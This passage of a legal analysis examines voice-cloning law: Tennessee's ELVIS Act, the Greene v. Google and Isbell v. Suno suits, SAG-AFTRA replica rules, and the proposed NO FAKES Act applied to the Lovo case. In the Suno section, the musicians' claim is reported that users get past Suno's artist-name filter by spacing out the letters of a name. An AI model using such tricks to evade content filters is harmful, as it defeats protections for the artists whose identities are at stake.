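New York's statute applies only to advertising and trade, while Tennessee's ban on publishing an unauthorized voice has no such limit. Tennessee's definition of voice also includes simulations made without a computer. Read literally, the ban could cover a comedian's impression or a tribute singer.

The Act has exceptions for news and sports coverage, comment, criticism, scholarship, satire, parody and fleeting uses. A film may also portray a real person, unless it is meant to pass, and does pass, as an authentic recording of them. But the exceptions apply only "to the extent such use is protected by the First Amendment", the constitutional guarantee of free speech. This makes them close to circular, because a comedian who wants to know whether the Act allows a parody must first work out whether the First Amendment protects it.

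Defenders of such laws can cite a 1977 Supreme Court decision in which a television station had broadcast a human cannonball's entire act. The Court held that the First Amendment did not stop him from suing, because the broadcast threatened his living. A clone of Lehrman's voice reading a company's sales script is much like that broadcast, since it expresses no view about him and lets the company avoid hiring him. The argument fits the facts in Lovo well but is rather weak against the comedian, who adds something of their own.

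No court appears to have decided what "primary purpose or function" means or whether the Act goes too far. A lawsuit against the music generator Suno includes a claim under Tennessee law and could produce an early ruling.

### Greene v. Google

David Greene, a former National Public Radio host, sued Google in a California state court in January 2026. In his complaint, *Greene v. Google* (2026), he alleges that the company used his voice without permission to develop NotebookLM, which turns a user's documents into a podcast with artificial hosts. He says the default male host has his sound, cadence and mannerisms. Google says the voice belongs to a professional actor it paid, according to Particle.news' *David Greene Sues Google, Alleging NotebookLM Cloned His Voice*. According to the same report, the suit cites a forensic analysis that gave only 53 to 60 percent confidence that Google had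 trained the voice on Greene's recordings.

Google moved the case to federal court, arguing that Greene was really complaining about copied recordings and that copyright law therefore displaced his state claims. Judge Charles Breyer of the US District Court for the Northern District of California disagreed and sent the case back to state court in his *Order Granting Motion to Remand* (2026). He reasoned that Greene's claims concerned the software's output, a voice like his, and that copyright does not cover a voice. Breyer relied on a 1988 decision in favor of the singer Bette Midler, after an advertiser hired a soundalike to imitate her voice, and he saw no reason to treat a machine differently from a human mimic. He did not cite *Lehrman*, where Oetken had reached the same view about copyright and New York's publicity statute in a footnote.

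In October 2026 a California judge overruled Google's demurrer, the state's equivalent of a motion to dismiss (Coats, 2026, *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court*). Greene's case can go ahead, but he still has to prove his claims, and his facts are harder to establish than Lehrman's because Lovo's lawyers admitted which recordings it had used. If Google did hire an actor who happens to sound like Greene, the case will raise the same problem of the innocent soundalike that troubled Oetken in his trademark ruling.

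California law also lets Greene sue under the common law for imitation of a voice, which New York law does not allow. In Midler's case, the court held that the state's publicity statute did not cover an imitation, because the advertiser had not used her actual voice, but it let her sue under the common law. Greene has brought both statutory and common-law claims.

### Isbell v. Suno

The musicians Jason Isbell, David Lowery, Guy Forsyth and Eduardo Calle sued Suno in a Massachusetts federal court in August 2026. Their *Class Action Complaint* (2026) relies on New York's Section 51 and Tennessee's publicity law, among other laws. They accuse Suno of building musicians' identities into its model, so that a user can type an artist's name and get music that evokes that artist.

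In early November, Suno asked the court to dismiss the suit. According to *Suno Asks Judge to Dismiss Isbell Likeness Suit, Citing First Amendment* (Klein, 2026), the company argues that naming an artist is protected shorthand for a style, the way a studio producer might ask for more of an Isbell feel. Suno also says its software replaces artists' names with descriptions, so that "Duran Duran" becomes a list of genres including synth-pop. The musicians answer that users can get past the filter by putting spaces between the letters of a name.

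This is a weaker case about voices than *Lehrman*, because a musical style is much less personal than a voice and many artists may share the same style. It is a stronger case about names, because the user types the artist's name.

On November 24 the musicians filed an amended complaint with sixteen more plaintiffs, including The Chicks and the estates of Willie Colón and Sam Moore. Suno had argued that the original four could not sue under the laws of states where they did not live. The new complaint adds living plaintiffs from ten more states, according to *16 Artists Join Suno Class Action As Judge Denies Dismissal* (Houghton, 2026). The musicians' lawyers evidently took the residence argument seriously, which suggests that a New Yorker may have trouble suing under Tennessee's law.

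Judge Angel Kelley denied Suno's motion the next day "in light of the amended complaint". The motion had attacked a complaint that the musicians had since replaced. Houghton presents the denial as keeping the case alive, but The Tokyo Ticker (2026), in *Your voice is not a genre*, rightly calls it procedural. Kelley did not decide whether the musicians' publicity claims were sound, so the ruling neither follows nor rejects *Lehrman*. Suno can make the same arguments again in a new motion.

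## Union agreements and the proposed NO FAKES Act

Publicity law lets actors sue after a company has cloned their voice. SAG-AFTRA, the union for American screen and broadcast performers, tries to set the terms for cloning beforehand by bargaining with the companies that hire its members.

### What the strikes won

SAG-AFTRA struck the film and television studios for almost four months in 2023, partly over AI. Members approved the resulting contract by 78 percent to 22, on a turnout of 38 percent (SAG-AFTRA, 2023). The contract covers two kinds of digital replicas, which are computer-made imitations of a performer's voice or likeness. A studio makes an "employment-based" replica with the performer's help, usually by scanning or recording them on a job. An "independently created" replica is made from existing material, without the performer taking part. The studio generally needs consent for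 either kind and has to describe the intended use in reasonably specific terms. When it puts an employment-based replica in a scene, it pays the performer for the days they would have worked in person. The contract sets no minimum rate for independently created replicas, so performers have to negotiate their own.

The union's animation agreements apply more directly to voice actors' work. According to SAG-AFTRA's *Summary of the Tentative 2023 Television Animation Agreement* (2024), a producer that uses a "synthetic voice" instead of an actor must notify the union and bargain over payment. A producer that prompts an AI system with an actor's name to generate a voice needs that actor's consent.

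Video game performers were on strike from July 2024 to June 2025. They won consent and disclosure rules for replicas, and the right to suspend their consent to new material during a strike. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement*, the employer must also send a usage report within 90 days of a game's release, showing which characters used a replica and how the employer calculated the performer's pay. Such a report would have helped Lehrman, who can only estimate how many projects used his voice.

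The 2026 film and television contract runs from July 2026 to June 2030. It bars producers from replacing a striking performer with a replica of that performer, and requires an "articulable business reason" for scanning anyone, as TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan* reports. It also has new terms on synthetic performers, which are wholly artificial and do not copy any one person. To use one in a human role, a producer must show that it would bring "significant additional value". The contract does not define that phrase, but the producer must compare the synthetic performer with both a union member in person and a replica of that member, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*.

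### Licensed clones and Darth Vader

SAG-AFTRA doesn't oppose voice cloning as such. In 2024 it signed agreements with three voice AI companies: Replica Studios, which made voices for video games; Narrativ, which makes audio advertisements; and Ethovox, which was building a general voice model. Under the Narrativ agreement, actors set their own price, at or above the union's minimum for audio commercials, and approve each advertisement. Lovo's subscribers, by contrast, paid a monthly fee and didn't seek approval from the actors whose voices they used.

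A union may object to an AI voice even when the person whose voice is copied, or that person's family, has consented. In May 2025 the video game *Fortnite* introduced a Darth Vader who could talk with players in an AI version of James Earl Jones's voice. Jones had died the year before, and his family had agreed to the project. SAG-AFTRA filed an unfair labor practice charge with the National Labor Relations Board against Llama Productions, a subsidiary of the game's maker, Epic Games. The union alleged that the company had replaced union work with AI voices without giving notice or bargaining. It was defending the jobs of other actors, who had voiced Vader in earlier games by matching Jones's delivery. Publicity law does not protect those actors here because their own voices were not copied.

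### Could the union rules have helped Lehrman and Sage?

The union agreements could not have governed the two Fiverr jobs. Lovo ordered the recordings in 2019 and 2020, before the union won its first detailed replica rules for film and television in 2023. The agreements also bind only the employers who sign them. Lehrman and Sage base their contract claim on the Fiverr chats and the site's terms, not on any union contract.

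If a similar agreement had applied, Lovo would have needed specific consent to clone the voices, and the actors would not have had to work out what to ask a stranger online. But a company that hides its name and purpose is unlikely to sign a union contract. These agreements work best against studios that regularly hire union performers.

New York and California have extended part of this protection to performers without a union. Laws that took effect in both states on January 1, 2025 cover contract clauses that let a company use a digital replica in place of the performer's own work. Such a clause is unenforceable if it lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses and the performer had neither a lawyer negotiating the replica rights nor a union agreement covering them. California makes an exception for uses consistent with the contract and with the basic character of the original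 performance.

Fiverr's standard voice-over license, which allows "any purpose except" commercials, looks like the kind of clause these laws were written for. If Lovo made the same deal today, it would have trouble relying on those words to sell a clone that does the actor's job. But striking out a clause only removes a defense, so the actor would still need a claim for breach of contract or under Section 51, for example.

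### The right in the NO FAKES Act

Since 2023, Congress has been considering a national right through the Nurture Originals, Foster Art, and Keep Entertainment Safe (NO FAKES) Act. Its lead Senate sponsors are Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026) counts the May 2026 version as the fourth in about three years. The details below come from the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), the substitute text that Coons offered for himself and Blackburn.

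The NO FAKES Act would give every individual, famous or not, the right to authorize digital replicas of their voice or visual likeness. It defines a replica as a newly created, computer-generated and "highly realistic" representation that people can readily identify as that individual. The replica must appear in a recording, image, audiovisual work or transmission in which the person did not perform, or in one that materially alters the character of their performance.

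People could license this right during their lifetime but not sell it outright. It would pass to their heirs for ten years after death. The heirs could renew it five years at a time, up to 70 years after the death, as long as they kept the voice or likeness in public use.

Under the proposed NO FAKES Act, a living adult's license could last no more than ten years and would have to be in writing, signed, and reasonably specific about the intended uses. A child's license could last no more than five years, would end by the time the child turned 18, and would need a court's approval. None of these conditions would apply to a license under a union agreement that covers replicas, so the Act would leave SAG-AFTRA's negotiated terms in place.

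Under the proposed NO FAKES Act, Lovo would have to produce a license signed by Lehrman and Sage, whereas in the contract dispute they had to find a writing signed by Lovo before they could enforce its promises. Lovo's best document would be the message to Lehrman that mentioned speech synthesis, but the buyer who sent it had promised to use the recordings only for academic research.

### Applying the bill to Lovo

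If Lovo repeated its conduct after the bill became law, playing Sage's original recording to investors would not violate the law, because she performed those words herself. Her copyright already covers that use. The clone that Lovo played next to the recording would count as a replica, and posting the presentation on YouTube would make the clone available to the public.

The bill would also not cover training. Donaldson (2026), a lawyer at Holland & Knight, writes in a summary that companies would be liable if they "produce or distribute" an unauthorized replica, but the substitute lists only public acts such as displaying, distributing and transmitting one. A company could build a clone in private without breaking this law, so the actors would still depend on contract and copyright at the training stage.

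Selling the clones is the most difficult of the four acts to place. The bill has a toolmaker rule, which covers a product or service that meets any one of three tests:

- Its maker primarily designed it to produce unauthorized replicas of a "specifically identified individual or individuals".
- It has only limited commercial value apart from producing such replicas.
- Its maker, or someone working with the maker, markets it for that purpose.

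As in Tennessee, Lovo would ask the court to consider Genny as a whole, and the actors would ask it to consider each clone separately. The actors would also have to show that Lovo had "specifically identified" Lehrman and Sage, even though it sold their voices as Kyle Snow and Sally Coleman. Lovo would say that it had named nobody. The actors would answer that each model reproduces the voice of one particular person, whom Lovo could identify from its own records. Their reading fits the bill's purpose better, because otherwise a company could escape the rule by inventing a name, a loophole Oetken refused to open in New York law. The drafters could remove the doubt by stating that a false name makes no difference.

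The answer matters because, under a safe harbor, a company whose tool falls outside the toolmaker rule would not be liable for its customers' replicas merely for supplying the software. Lovo could still be liable for replicas it published itself, including the samples in its catalog.

Lovo would be liable only if it also knew, or deliberately avoided knowing, that it lacked authorization. It would presumably repeat that the use was "fully permissioned", which is hard to believe given the promises its buyers made in the chats. The bill also excuses a company that removes the material as soon as it can after learning of the violation. That exception would suit a business that had unknowingly bought someone else's clone, but Lovo built these two itself, and the actors say both stayed available for months after their lawyer complained.

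Simon Johnson's team at MIT would probably not be liable, since it presumably did not know that the clone was unauthorized, and the bill exempts nonprofit universities acting without a commercial purpose. An advertiser that used Kyle Snow in good faith would not be liable at first, but it would have to pull the commercial promptly once it learned that the clone was unauthorized.

### Damages and time limits

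Under the proposed NO FAKES Act, a company such as Lovo would owe at least $25,000 for each unlawful product or service and $25,000 for each work containing an unauthorized replica. An individual would owe at least $5,000. The injured person could instead claim their actual losses plus the defendant's profits, if that total were higher. Courts could add punitive damages for willful violations and would have to award attorney's fees to a winning plaintiff.

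For a working voice actor, this is a considerable improvement on New York's Section 51, which has no minimum award. Sage would also have three years to sue from when she discovered, or should have discovered, the violation, instead of Section 51's one year from publication.

The bill deals fairly well with newcomers who happen to sound like someone else. The right covers computer-generated voices, so it would not apply to a human reading a script. If a company publishes an artificial voice that resembles someone purely by coincidence, it would not be liable unless that person has both public recognition and a commercially valuable voice. A well-known broadcaster like David Greene has both, so coincidence alone would not be a complete defense for Google in a case like his, although Google could still argue that it did not know it had made a replica of him.

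### What platforms would have to do

Websites that mostly carry users' uploads would need an agent to receive complaints. After a valid notice, the site would have to take the replica down as soon as feasible and remove later uploads of the same file by matching its digital fingerprint, a code unique to that file. Sites that ignored these duties in bad faith would face damages of up to $750,000 per work. The bill classes the new right as intellectual property, which takes it outside Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from most claims over what their users post.

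Lehrman could use this procedure against a stranger's video without suing anyone, but he would have to find the video first, because the bill creates no general duty to monitor for replicas.

### Which state laws would survive

The bill would preempt, or displace, state claims over digital replicas in "expressive works", a term it does not define, but it lists several exceptions. The largest covers claims about digital replicas under state statutes or common law in existence on January 2, 2025. Tennessee's ELVIS Act and New York's Sections 50 and 51 predate that cutoff, and the New York and California contract laws took effect one day before it. A separate exception protects older state claims against toolmakers. States could also keep passing laws on sexually explicit and election-related replicas.

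A future defendant might argue that New York's right against voice clones did not exist on that date, since Oetken recognized it only in July 2025. That argument looks weak because he was interpreting a statute that already covered voices rather than making new law.

The bill would have a greater effect on states without a law of their own. *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*, a summary from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, describes the bill as "preempting future state laws regulating digital replicas". That description is broader than the bill's text, under which states could arguably still regulate replicas outside expressive works, perhaps including some advertising.

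### No help for past clones

The NO FAKES Act would not help Lehrman and Sage with what Lovo has already done. Liability would apply only to conduct after enactment, and the main provisions would take effect 180 days later.

The bill would also limit liability for conduct "covered by a license or contract" to cases where the parties signed that contract after enactment. This could protect conduct under old and very vague agreements for years. If someone bought the two voice models from Lovo's bankruptcy trustee and put them back on sale, the buyer might argue that the Fiverr deals still covered them. Lehrman and Sage would reply that those deals never permitted clones, so the buyer would face the same dispute over chat messages that Lovo did.

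### The argument over free speech

Supporters of the NO FAKES Act want a single national rule that applies to strangers as well as employers. SAG-AFTRA's open letter for the bill drew 16,000 signatures, according to Fuster (2026), in *SAG-AFTRA's Anti-Deepfake Bill Endorsement Draws 16,000 Signatures*. Senator Marsha Blackburn's office (2026) lists the National Association of Voice Actors among the other supporters. The RIAA, the record companies' trade group, also supports the bill. IPWatchdog's *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage* (2026) reports that RIAA head Mitch Glazier cites a figure that 92 percent of consumers worry about the effects of deepfakes. The figure shows concern about deepfakes but doesn't measure support for the bill.

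The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, criticized the previous version of the bill in June 2025. It argued that the bill would create a new system of censorship in which platforms would take down lawful speech whenever someone complained and use filters to keep it down. It also objected that the bill would target tools and let people who said a replica depicted them unmask anonymous users without proving their case.

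Some of these objections have less force against the 2026 text. The fingerprint rule covers matching copies of a file, not every voice that sounds similar, and the toolmaker rule does not apply to general-purpose software. The sponsors have added a counter-notice, which lets a user contest a removal. Anyone who knowingly sends a false complaint, or fails to consider in good faith whether an exception applies, would owe at least $25,000.

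The counter-notice offers users limited protection. A person who complains has to sign a notice and state a good-faith belief that the replica is unauthorized. A user who wants the material restored must provide a signature witnessed by a notary, make a statement under penalty of perjury and agree to face suit in federal court. Even then, the platform may choose not to restore it. Most people who had posted a joke would probably not pursue a counter-notice.

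The objection about anonymity also still applies, because a court clerk would have to issue a subpoena for the user's identity if the paperwork was in order, without a judge first considering whether the material was parody.

The bill's exceptions are clearer on paper than Tennessee's. They cover news, documentaries, commentary, criticism, satire, parody and fleeting uses, mostly without requiring the speaker to prove that the First Amendment protects the use. But the commentary and parody exception requires a use "consistent with the public interest", and platforms would have to apply that phrase quickly while facing a possible lawsuit. The rules suit a cloned voice in a sales video fairly well, but they are much riskier for political satire, where removing a clip for two weeks can do most of the harm of removing it permanently.

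### Where the bill stands

The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously by voice vote on June 18, 2026, and six days later it went on the Senate's calendar, according to BillTrack50 (2026). On September 30 Blackburn asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected. He asked whether the bill might apply to satire from The Onion or the AI-generated videos that President Trump shares, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026).

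Blackburn denied that the bill threatened free speech and described it as a defense against online scams. Coons called it "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is" and pointed to its hearings and committee work. His answer addressed procedure more than Cruz's question about satire. Cruz had voted for the bill in committee and offered to keep working on it.

His objection blocked only the shortcut, so the Senate could still hold an ordinary vote. But unless both chambers pass the bill before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next one.
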